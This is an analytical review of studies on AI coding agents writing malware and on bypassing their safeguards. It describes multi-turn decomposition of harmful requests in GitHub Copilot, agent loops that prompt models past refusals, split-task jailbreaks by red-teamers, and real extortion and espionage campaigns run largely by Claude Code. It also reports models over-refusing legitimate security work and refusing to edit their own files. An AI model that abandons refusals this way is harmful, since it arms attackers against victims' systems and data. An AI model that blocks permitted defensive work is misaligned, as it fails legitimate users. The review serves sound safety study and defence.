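The drop is much steeper with one file, where only 4 of 78 accepted tasks end in a runnable program. Saha and colleagues blame missing software libraries, missing starting points and incomplete edits. Some failures may also come from the files themselves, because RMCBench took its code from public repositories, and old malware may not run in a modern test environment even when complete. Running the original files would show how many could have worked.

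Existing code made the agents much more willing to help but, on average, only slightly more likely to produce a program that ran. Across the six models tested in both settings, acceptance rose from 56% in the empty workspace to 84% with several files, while the share of runnable programs rose only from 28% to 31%. These figures exclude the smaller Llama, which appears only in the empty-workspace results.

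Models varied widely around this average. GPT-4.1 produced runnable malware in 19% of attempts in the empty workspace and 44% in the workspace with several files, while Mistral Large's rate fell from 41% to 23%. Existing code may raise the rate most for cautious but capable models, because refusals were their main obstacle and they can usually finish the program once they agree.

The settings also differ in how much the agent contributes. In most of RMCBench's completion tasks, Chen and colleagues removed a short passage from a malware file, 3.8 lines on average. Someone who has the rest of the file already has nearly all of the malware and may not need an agent. The empty workspace better tests what a person without programming skills could obtain.

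### Do the published figures hold up?

In their review, Young and Moody report the main figures correctly, apart from small rounding differences. They give mean success rates of about 71% with one file and 75% with several, while the detailed results are 71.17% and 74.06%. They also call 32% of multi-file outputs "instantly deployable", and the detailed figure is 31.27%. "Runnable" would be more accurate, because the check looked for errors and did not test whether anyone could use the program in an attack.

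The paper appears to overstate how much o1's attack success rate rose when requests avoided malicious keywords. Saha and colleagues report a 3.45-fold increase, from 18.75% to 64.71%. Their detailed results give 26.47% for the second figure, and only this lower number fits o1's overall rate of 22.61%. The increase was therefore about 1.4-fold.

The general finding still holds after this correction. Across the seven models, the success rate was 44.8% for requests with explicit keywords and 70.7% for those without. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 15% and 49%. Some of these extra successes may be less serious than they look, because a description without a stated purpose can also fit legitimate work. For example, engineers send large amounts of traffic to their own servers to test their capacity.

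### How an agent can overturn a refusal

Saha and colleagues also sent the 80 explicit requests straight to the models, without the agent software. They report that the agent raised the attack success rate by an average of 1.6 times:

| Model | Without agent | With agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.14% | 15.00% |
| o1 | 10.00% | 18.75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.42% | 63.75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.25% | 26.25% |
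| Mistral Large | 32.35% | 57.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.75% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.00% | 72.50% |

The 1.6 figure is the average of seven ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models that started from a low rate. The mean success rate rose from 31.4% to 44.8%, a factor of about 1.4. The 1.6 figure also applies only to explicit requests in an empty workspace, a restriction that Young and Moody leave out of their summary.

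Another weakness of the comparison is that three of the seven rates without an agent are impossible with one attempt at each of 80 requests. GPT-4.1's rate, for example, is 34.14%, and 34.14% of 80 is not a whole number. The team may have excluded some responses for those models. Still, six of the seven models became less safe in the agent, and RedCode had also found that models were less safe in an agent, using a different agent and mostly different models.

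The team read the agents' logs to explain the change. In a chat, a model that refuses usually does nothing more until the user writes again. An agent works in a loop and is supposed to finish without human help, so OpenHands answered a refusal with an automatic message encouraging the model to continue. The model then planned its next step, often recasting the task as an educational demonstration, and expanded partial code into a full program over later turns.

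This account is plausible, but we can't tell from the logs how much each part of the loop contributed. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4.1 abandons a refusal, yet it was the only model to do better in the agent than outside it. Something else about the agent seems to have made it safer overall. Repeating the test without the automatic message would show whether that message caused most of the effect.

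### Keeping the refusal in force

Saha and colleagues recommend that agents carry a refusal forward through later planning steps, and that any decision to override it be recorded. They also suggest treating code execution as a privileged action that requires a check first, and screening the whole project instead of the latest request.

Some evidence suggests that the first idea works. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 as agents on harmful tasks, and neither refused any of them in the basic set-up. The researchers then added a separate step for reasoning about safety and made refusal one of the actions the agent could choose. Refusals rose to over 90% for both models, which still completed 93% and 99% of harmless tasks. The tasks were not limited to malware, so the gain in a coding agent could be smaller.

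Extra caution can also block ordinary work. *SkillShield* (2026) measured how often six models refused 731 harmless programming tasks after receiving additional security instructions. In 32 of 36 configurations, they refused at most 0.68% of the tasks. But one set of instructions, which the system had distilled from earlier failures, made Qwen3 refuse 16.3%. The broad warning signs in such instructions can also appear in legitimate code.

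Checks on the workspace carry a similar risk. In preliminary tests for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own files for untrusted code that needed a malware audit and refused to edit them. The testers had to tell every agent that the files belonged to it.

### Would the programs do any harm?

A program can run without errors and still fail as malware. It might search the wrong folder, contact a server that doesn't exist or stop when antivirus software detects it. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) argues that testers have to compare what a generated program does with what real malware does. Its researchers ran both in separate virtual machines (simulated computers isolated from the real one) and recorded the events each program caused. JAWS-Bench makes no such comparison, so its 27% probably includes some programs that would not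 work as malware.

The figure could also be too low. A program that crashes because of one missing library may need only a small repair, which a user could ask the agent to make. The share that runs also varies by type of malware. In JAWS-Bench, 61% of attempts at adware, which displays unwanted advertising, succeeded and 56% ran. For rootkits, which hide deep inside an operating system, 64% of attempts succeeded but only 26.5% ran.

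A language model wrote the multi-file projects, which further limits those results. The projects may be tidier than real malware and easier for another model to complete, and they may also contain faults that prevented a correct completion from running. The written requests are more realistic in origin because Chen and colleagues based them on malicious code from GitHub, but they have been public since 2024. Developers could have trained later models to refuse them, which would make those models look safer than they are.

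### Other agents and newer models

Saha and colleagues found similar trends with OpenAI's Codex and SWE-agent, another open-source agent, but results could differ considerably in products that add safeguards outside the model. In *MobileCybench* (2026), which tested whether agents could find security flaws in mobile apps, the provider's safety system intervened in 25.0% of Claude Code's runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and 42.4% with Opus 5. In 11 of the 66 affected runs, the agent still demonstrated a flaw. No such blocks occurred when other companies' models ran in an agent called OpenCode. Because the test changed the model and the software together, it can't show which mattered more.

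All seven models in JAWS-Bench are now old, and newer ones vary widely in how often they refuse malicious requests. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on attacks against websites. Six refused almost nothing, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused some tasks. The paper's tasks differ from those in JAWS-Bench, so the results don't show whether models accept more or fewer malicious requests than they did in 2025.

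A current agent that accepted the same 61 requests would probably turn more than 27 of them into programs that run, because coding agents have improved a great deal since the JAWS-Bench tests and many of the failures there were ordinary programming mistakes. Guo and colleagues also found a moderate correlation, 0.448, between models' scores on ordinary programming tests and on malware-writing tasks.

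## GitHub Copilot in 2026: refusal in chat, compliance in project work

The agents in JAWS-Bench received each malicious task in a single request. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, released in July 2026, Abhishek Kumar and Carsten Maple of the Alan Turing Institute in London tested requests spread over a longer session. They report that GitHub Copilot refused nearly all of 204 harmful requests made in one step, but complied with all 204 when they spread each one over ordinary development work.

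The contrast is good evidence that a model's refusals in chat do not predict what it will do later in a project. The perfect score is weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because it comes from four long sessions that all followed the same script.

### Four models under four conditions

Kumar and Maple took their requests from three public collections. Hammurabi's Code contains harmful programming tasks, such as writing malware, while HarmBench and AdvBench cover harmful requests of many kinds. The researchers kept the set fairly small because they wanted people, not a judge model, to assess the outputs.

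The researchers used Copilot Chat 0.30.3 in VS Code 1.103.0, with the default settings, between 2 April and 22 June 2026. Copilot lets users choose the underlying model. The researchers tested two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) and two from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash).

Each model received every request under four conditions. In three single-step baselines, the request arrived as a chat message, in a data file the model had to read and answer, or as part of one instruction to edit code. The fourth condition spread the request over multiple turns of ordinary development work. The researchers supplied the harmful questions but no harmful answers, so the models wrote all the content that counted as a success.

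Only specific, actionable outputs that did what the request asked counted as successes. Refusals, partial answers, general discussion and bare warnings did not.

| Collection | Requests | Attempts across four models | Successes in each baseline | Successes in the multi-turn condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hammurabi's Code | 78 | 312 | 8 | 312 |
| HarmBench | 75 | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| AdvBench | 51 | 204 | 0 | 204 |
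| Total | 204 | 816 | 8 (1%) | 816 (100%) |

Gemini 3.1 Pro produced four of the eight baseline successes, Gemini 3.5 Flash two, and each Claude model one. Eight successes are too few to rank the models. All eight involved programming tasks, which fits earlier evidence that models refuse harmful code less reliably than harmful prose. But AdvBench has been public since 2023 and HarmBench since 2024, so developers may have trained their models to refuse prompts from both, as they may have done with the written requests in JAWS-Bench.

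In 2024, placing a harmful request in code got Copilot's completion tool to comply almost every time. In this study's code-editing baseline, a single request to edit code worked no more often than asking in chat. The products, models and requests all differ, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure improvement. The baseline is still encouraging because the four newer models usually recognised a harmful request in code, and some replied that they could not change the code to produce harmful responses.

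*CodeAttack* offered two explanations for weak safeguards in code. Safety training may not carry over from conversation to code, or a bias towards finishing the program may outweigh it. These results fit the second explanation better, because if the first were right, the code-editing baseline should have produced many more successes. Kumar and Maple favour a similar explanation.

Much of the content had little to do with software. The Next Web's *Researchers broke GitHub Copilot’s safety by hiding harm in a workflow* mentions requests for ways to fool a breathalyser and to smuggle cash out of the United States. For requests for programs, the raters read the outputs, and the study reports no test of whether the code ran. JAWS-Bench found that much harmful-looking code fails when run, so the count of 816 successes does not show how many of the outputs were working tools.

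### What the fixed conditions establish

Kumar and Maple used the same requests, models, editor and settings in all four conditions, which rules out some simple explanations for the gap. The models refused the requests in chat, so they could recognise them as harmful. Putting a request in a file or a code edit doesn't explain the gap by itself, because those baselines had the same success counts as direct chat.

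The multi-turn condition had more turns, more project material in the context and different wording than the baselines. The researchers conclude that the multi-turn workflow caused the failure. That seems right for the workflow as a whole, but because all three changed at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

A useful control would be an equally long session of harmless programming that ends with the plain request. If the models still refused, session length alone could not explain the result. Testers could then remove one element of the script at a time.

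Kumar and Maple also did not run their script on the same models outside Copilot, so their design doesn't separate Copilot's effects from those of the models inside it. This leaves it unclear how much of the repair is GitHub's responsibility and how much is Anthropic's and Google's.

The results are also somewhat uncertain because companies can change the instructions, filters and models in hosted systems without telling users. The tests ran for almost twelve weeks, so an update could have come between a baseline and the matching multi-turn session. Updates are very unlikely to explain a jump from 1% to 100% in four models from two companies, but they make the exact result hard to reproduce.

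### How certain is 816 out of 816?

If the 816 outputs were independent trials, the lower 95% confidence limit for the true success rate would be

0.05^(1/816) ≈ 0.996

or 99.6%. But the trials were not independent. Each model went through the multi-turn condition in one session, and the researchers added the requests in batches. After a model had complied with the first batch, its own answers were part of the context for the next, which probably made further compliance more likely.

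A very cautious analysis would treat each session as a single trial. There were four successes in four sessions, so the lower limit would be

0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47

or 47%. On this view, the data can't exclude a script that fails in about half of new sessions. The real uncertainty probably lies somewhere between these extremes, and a few more sessions per model would reduce it considerably.

The baselines may have had the opposite problem, since each model also went through each baseline in one session. Its earlier refusals may have remained in the context and made the next refusal more likely. Starting a new session for every request would remove both effects but would take far longer in the multi-turn condition.

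The ratings are hard to evaluate for a different reason. The researchers first checked the multi-turn outputs themselves and judged all of them harmful. Two experts then labelled the same 816 outputs independently, without knowing which model had written which, and marked every one as a success. Studies of this kind often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement between raters for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

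Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater used each label. Both raters used the same single label for every item, so pₒ and pₑ are both 1 and kappa is undefined (0/0).

Complete agreement could mean that every output was clearly harmful, or that the raters were lenient because they saw only outputs from the multi-turn condition and had no refusals or harmless answers to reject.

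Including some failed outputs would have helped. Suppose the raters had also received 204 refusals and each had marked 80% of the full set as successes. Chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and raw agreement of 98% would give a kappa of about 0.94. More importantly, the refusals would have shown whether the raters could tell a failure from a success.

Lenient rating can't plausibly explain the main finding. Even if the experts were wrong about half of the outputs, 408 successes would remain, compared with 8 in each baseline.

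### Other products, replications and replies

The study tested only Copilot, with models from two companies. Kumar and Maple suggest repeating it on the similar coding tools Cursor, Cline and Windsurf, and on models from other developers. The Next Web states that nothing about the method is specific to Copilot, which may well be true, but the study doesn't show it.

*Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best outside support for the Copilot result. In its coding-agent tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI produced harmful content 72% to 94% of the time, although the same models refuse direct requests for it. The study used a different method, so it doesn't replicate that result, and it doesn't show how often such failures occur in ordinary use.

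No direct replication appears to have been published. Kumar and Maple reasonably withheld their exact prompts and the harmful outputs to prevent misuse, so another team would have to write its own script. If that script failed, nobody could tell whether the companies had fixed the problem or the new script was worse. The researchers could reduce this difficulty by sharing the materials privately with a few trusted testers.

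The first harmful output appeared after about six exchanges, but the researchers used a fixed script and did not look for the shortest session that would work. A monitor therefore cannot safely ignore conversations with fewer than six exchanges.

Kumar and Maple disclosed their findings to GitHub and the model providers. According to The Next Web, they also contacted Anthropic, Google and GitHub for comment, and none seems to have replied publicly.

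GitHub's bug bounty rules refer flaws in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code to Microsoft, as they do for inline suggestions. GitHub dismissed an earlier jailbreak as off-topic chat, but that description fits this jailbreak poorly because the sessions consisted of programming work, even when the harmful content was about something else.

### Inspecting files and judging whole sessions

Kumar and Maple propose that assistants inspect the files an agent writes as well as its chat replies. In their tests, the harmful content appeared in code or data. GitHub defines content filtering as scanning prompts and responses before the user sees them. This definition does not mention files, so it is unclear whether a file edit counts as a response.

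File inspection can catch a harmful answer however the user obtained it. It would be less useful when each file looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous. It also has to distinguish harmful content from legitimate copies of it, such as malware samples in a security company's test files.

Their other main proposal is to judge the session as a whole, since no single turn contained the full harmful objective. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested this idea on simulated agent sessions. In 582 of them, a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and another 583 were harmless. A monitor, a second model that watches the first, gave each step a suspicion score. The researchers allowed false alarms on at most 10% of harmless sessions.

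| What the monitor saw and judged | Harmful sessions flagged | First flag at the right time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation so far, judged by its overall intent | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far, judged by the agent's current action | 94% | 43% |
| Key passages that another model call had extracted | 93% | 50% |

The monitor was clearly better at identifying harmful sessions when it had the whole conversation, but timing its first flag correctly was much harder. The researchers counted a first flag as well timed if it came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the action that completed the user's goal. Most badly timed flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. The timing figures also overstate the monitor's performance, because the researchers chose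 the best alarm threshold after seeing the results. Fixing the threshold in advance lowered the figures by about 12 percentage points on average.

A 10% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem in a popular product. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful. A monitor that flags 96% of harmful sessions would catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A company could use such flags to trigger a slower check, but it could hardly block every flagged session.

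Most monitor models also raised false alarms, flagging 28% to 48% of the sessions in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The subject of the conversation triggered these flags, even though the agent had done nothing harmful.

These results may not carry over to Copilot. A single model wrote the agent's side of every session and simulated the tools, and Pramod and colleagues warn that their scores don't measure how the monitor performs against users who deliberately try to evade it. Running a session monitor on the multi-turn sessions from the Copilot study would test this more directly.

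*SafeRedirect* (Pan, Wu and Yao, 2026) proposes a simpler defence that targets the bias towards finishing a task. It adds a standing instruction that explicitly allows a model to leave a task unfinished if completing it would require harmful content. In tests against the failure that Wu and colleagues describe, the instruction cut the average rate of unsafe output across seven models from 71.2% to 8.0%, while a general safety reminder only reduced it to 55.0%.

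Pan and colleagues removed parts of the instruction and found that permission to fail was important in all three models they checked. This supports the view that models comply partly because they have no acceptable way to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-5 had also refused far more often as agents once researchers made refusal an available action. However, Pan and colleagues tested only single exchanges, so the effect might weaken over a long session. With the instruction in place, GPT-5.2 produced no unsafe output, but Gemini 2.5 Pro remained partly vulnerable.

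### The cost to legitimate security work

People who defend computer systems need to discuss attacks, often in the same words as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse defenders' requests, using 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests had a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for malware analysis and 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an intruder can use them.

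Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B refused 21.8% of requests that stated the user's authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed those statements from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. A stricter monitor could easily have the same problem, refusing more often when users say they are authorised. The rates count vague or diluted answers as well as outright refusals, and they may be quite different today because all three models date from 2024.

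Some suspicion was reasonable, because anyone can claim to be a defender. Campbell and colleagues recommend using more of the conversation to judge intent, which could give better evidence of whether the user is repairing a system or preparing to attack one. Session-level checks could reduce mistaken refusals as well as jailbreaks, but only if monitors become much better at distinguishing repair from attack preparation.

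Developers still report this problem with current tools. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that new restrictions also affect legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer recounts that Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, and its safeguards then interrupted the work. This single account doesn't show how common such interruptions are.

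Anthropic offers an exemption programme for security work. Checking users' identities could solve a problem that their own claims of authorisation can't, and would let the company keep stricter limits for everyone else. But according to techtipsy, applicants have to provide identity documents, give up any exemption from data retention and wait several business days for a decision. That is too long for someone who needs to fix a vulnerability during an attack.

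## What AI companies report about misuse of their coding agents

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a test of its newest model, with the model's extra safeguards switched off. This is a fairly good score, but the test used a fixed list of prompts, so it is weak evidence of how the product would respond to someone who keeps trying. In 2025, a criminal and a state-backed group each used Claude Code to do a great deal of work before Anthropic stopped them.

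### Refusal rates in Claude Code

The 90.3% figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a public report on the company's pre-release tests. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has extra filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. The current versions, released in November, keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

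The test used 61 prompts that break Anthropic's usage policy, such as requests for malware or for software that monitors people without their consent. Another 61 prompts covered sensitive work that Claude should help with, such as checking a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times, for a total of 610 runs in each group.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
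| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 malicious runs. It differed from Mythos 5 by about two runs, which is too small a gap to be meaningful. Opus 5 failed to refuse in about 100, but it also completed the most legitimate work, so it may be more willing to help with anything related to security.

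Anthropic also gave 112 harmful tasks, such as unauthorised data collection, to agents that operate a computer. In this test, however, Opus 5 was more cautious than Mythos 5.1, refusing 93.75% of the tasks compared with 85.71%. A model's refusal rate as one kind of agent is therefore a poor guide to its refusal rate as another.

Results for earlier Claude models show that a model that refuses more malicious requests may also complete fewer legitimate ones. *Claude Code*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of malicious requests and completed 92.75% of legitimate ones. With an added reminder in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.94% and completed 97.47%. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also turned down more legitimate ones. The company has revised the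 test between releases, so small differences between these older figures and those in the table may not be real.

The test counts refusals but does not check whether the code worked when the model did not refuse. Anthropic also gives no result for the same 122 prompts with the extra safeguards switched on, as they would be for a Fable user.

Anthropic does publish results for harmful requests in general with and without one added layer, the standing instructions on its claude.ai website. Fable 5.1 responded harmfully to 5.33% of single requests across 16 policy areas without these instructions and to 0.47% with them. The improvement may be smaller in Claude Code, where the 90.3% figure already includes that product's own standing instructions.

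OpenAI is less specific about its progress. It says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles harmful requests to agents more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it improves on both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. Its examples for agents are planning violence and committing fraud, so we can't tell from this how often the model would write malware.

### Filters outside the model

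Fable's main protection against cyber misuse is a pair of filters that can override the model. The first is a probe, a small detector that monitors the model's internal activity across all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block.

Because a probe doesn't depend on a list of words, it should be harder to fool with unusual wording than the keyword sort that Cheng and colleagues proposed. Anthropic trained the second filter on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated testers generated, and gave extra weight to long agent sessions.

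When the filters block a request on most of Anthropic's interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The filters therefore mainly deny users Fable's greater skill, and whether users get any help depends on how Opus 4.8 responds. Anthropic found that this fallback makes Fable 5.1 perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

The filters also catch legitimate work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that safeguards were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and that some of those requests were harmless. Outside testers triggered the filters more often. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology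 and cybersecurity questions.

These figures are compatible because most sessions have nothing to do with security. The average across all users can stay low even when a security engineer triggers the filter constantly. The safeguard therefore largely disrupts the work of professionals who defend systems.

Anthropic has since narrowed what it blocks. It now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but still not in compiled programs, because attackers more often have to work from those. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did, though still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

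### A fixed test and a persistent user

A refusal rate is an average over prompts written in advance, so it doesn't measure whether a persistent user will eventually find a version of a request that works.

As with Amazon Q's success rate in 2024, the average doesn't show how the 59 failures were spread across the prompts. If they came from about six prompts that worked every time, an attacker would gain nothing by repeating any of the other 55. If every prompt had the same 9.7% chance of working on each run, trying one ten times would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Anthropic does not publish results for each prompt, so either pattern is possible.

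Real attackers also learn from each refusal and change their approach. A fixed test can't capture this, and it doesn't cover long conversations like those behind the 816 successes in the Copilot study. Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness in Mythos 5.1, which sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

To measure persistence more directly, Anthropic built an automated attacker from a model without the usual safety training. The attacker can call the protected model up to 400 times. It learns when a filter has blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. It pursues concrete goals, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether it achieved them in a sealed test environment. This measures danger much better than counting refusals does. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

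Anthropic also hired outside testers to attack Fable 5.1 with its filters on. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for publicly known vulnerabilities. The testers never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. They reported 11 possible breaks, one of which was permitted work. In the other ten, they divided the task into requests that each looked harmless.

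Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only after a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. That may be true, but to show it, the testers would have to give the weaker model the same tasks alone. If it failed, Fable's harmless-looking answers would have made the exploits possible.

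The other outside tests found little. The company 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, another testing company, extracted useful information for two of 200 queries, both on topics with legitimate as well as harmful uses.

Anthropic concludes that breaking the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. The evidence supports this for attackers who have a few days, but it is weaker for a well-funded group that can work for months. All of these testers worked for or with the company whose product they were judging.

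### When one jailbreak matters more than a rate

Anthropic now rates jailbreaks by severity as well as by how often they work. It asks how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that works only occasionally could therefore rank above one that works every time, if the first enabled many dangerous tasks and the second yielded only textbook material.

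By this standard, Anthropic has found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The US government evidently took a stricter view of one technique and responded by placing export controls on Anthropic's models in summer 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned around 1 July with a new filter that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases".

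The 99% figure is again for a known attack. It shows that Anthropic fixed a particular vulnerability fairly quickly, but an attacker who reads about the fix will look for a new variation that gets past the filter.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

Anthropic's August 2025 threat intelligence report described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal took personal records, among them medical and financial data, and threatened to publish them. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000.

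Claude Code wrote programs for this operation, searched for targets, collected credentials and helped break into networks. It also helped decide which data to take, analyzed the victims' finances to set the ransom and drafted the threatening notes. One person could therefore run a campaign that would normally have needed a team.

By the time Anthropic discovered the operation and banned the accounts, the criminal had reached the 17 organisations. Anthropic then built a filter for this type of activity, added a new detection method and gave technical details of the attack to the authorities.

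In November 2025 Anthropic reported a larger case, which it had detected in mid-September and attributed with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. It took usernames, passwords and private data, which Claude sorted by intelligence value.

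The group had deceived Claude about who was giving the instructions and why. Such deception still matters because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation it can't verify.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions for each target. Claude sometimes invented credentials that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. These hallucinations slowed the attackers down and meant that people still had to check its results.

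Anthropic investigated for about ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying the affected organisations and working with the authorities. It later expanded its detection systems and improved the filters that flag malicious activity.

### Doubts about the evidence

Several security researchers were sceptical of the November report. They mainly complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces such as internet addresses and file signatures that let others recognise an attack. Companies commonly publish these indicators after investigating an intrusion. Without them, defenders could not check their own networks for the same group, and nobody outside the company could test Anthropic's account of who was responsible.

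Critics also questioned how new the campaign was. The attackers relied mostly on standard, freely available hacking tools, which have automated parts of such attacks for years. Most of the targets seem to have kept the attackers out. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he doubted attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does.

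The 80% to 90% figure is particularly hard to assess. It could refer to the commands issued, the hours worked or the decisions made, which would give very different numbers. An ordinary scanning program issues nearly all the commands in its part of an attack, but nobody would say it did most of the work. It would be more informative to count the decisions that a skilled person would otherwise have had to make.

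Anthropic corrected one error within a day, changing its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. The company does not appear to have published the missing technical traces since. It has reasonable grounds for sharing them only with victims and authorities, since a public list can show attackers how the company detected them. But it could surely have released some once the accounts were closed.

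Anthropic's claim that attackers used Claude Code to break into real organisations seems likely to be true. The company had little to gain from inventing a failure of its own safeguards, although it sells AI for cyber defence and so benefits when people believe that AI attacks are formidable. Its attribution of the attacks to China and its figure for the share of work done by the AI deserve less confidence, because they rest on Anthropic's word.

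Neither case can show how common misuse is, because a company can only report what it detects and it chooses which cases to publish. More reports in a given year could reflect more crime, better detection or a greater willingness to publish.

### What account monitoring adds

A user can try again after a refusal, but a company that monitors accounts can connect the user's requests over days or weeks and close the account.

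A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability b. If the user keeps going until one of these happens, the chance of succeeding first is

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × b)

Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse 9.7% of malicious runs. If p is 9.7% and there are no bans, a user who keeps trying always succeeds eventually. The chance of success falls to 52% if one in ten refused attempts leads to a ban, and to 18% if half of them do. The model's refusal rate is the same in all three cases. The ban rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that banned users can't open another account, though in practice many could.

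Monitoring should work best against long campaigns. An extortion scheme, for example, may need hundreds of successful requests, any of which could be noticed. If an investigator or automated system had only a 1% chance of noticing each request, the chance of catching the user within 300 requests would be about 95%. Someone who wants a single malicious program may need only one successful request, and would still have the program after being banned.

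Monitoring a whole account can also help against users who divide a harmful task between separate conversations, as Trajectory Labs did in some of its tests. A filter that checks one conversation at a time may not flag any of them. A monitor that covers the whole account is more likely to detect the task, unless the user has spread the work over several accounts or companies.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic retains business customers' data for 30 days for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to better manage malicious activity. For a coding agent, that data can include a customer's private source code.

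Account monitoring also works only if the attacker uses a company's service. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer has no account to monitor or close.

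## Personal data in generated code: the audits of 2023 and 2026

Account monitoring is meant to catch users who intend harm, but a model can also give a stranger's phone number to a developer who only wanted sample data. Two audits measured how often models that write code output real people's details. *CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) confirmed personal data in 1.7% of the outputs collected from Codex, the model then used in GitHub Copilot. (OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, is a different product.) *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 1.8% for three OpenAI models and 1.3% for two DeepSeek models.

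Both teams wrote their requests to draw out personal data, so these rates don't measure how often leaks happen during ordinary programming. The audits are good evidence that code-writing models output details of real people, but weaker evidence that the models had memorised those details. They also don't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2023.

### Auditing a model without its training data

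OpenAI and DeepSeek have not published these models' training data, so auditors can't check outputs against it. Both teams used public code on GitHub as a substitute. They collected many outputs, automatically discarded unlikely candidates, searched GitHub for the rest and checked the matches by hand.

An output with no match on GitHub might be a hallucination, or its source might have disappeared. The teams also discarded strings with very many matches, because a real person's phone number rarely appears in many separate projects, while a placeholder often does. Finally, two members of each team read the matching code to decide whether it held real personal information or something harmless, such as made-up test data.

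The audits divide personal information into three groups. Identifiable data includes names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and birth dates. Private data includes identity numbers, medical records and bank statements. Secret data includes passwords, access keys, card numbers and usernames, although usernames are often public.
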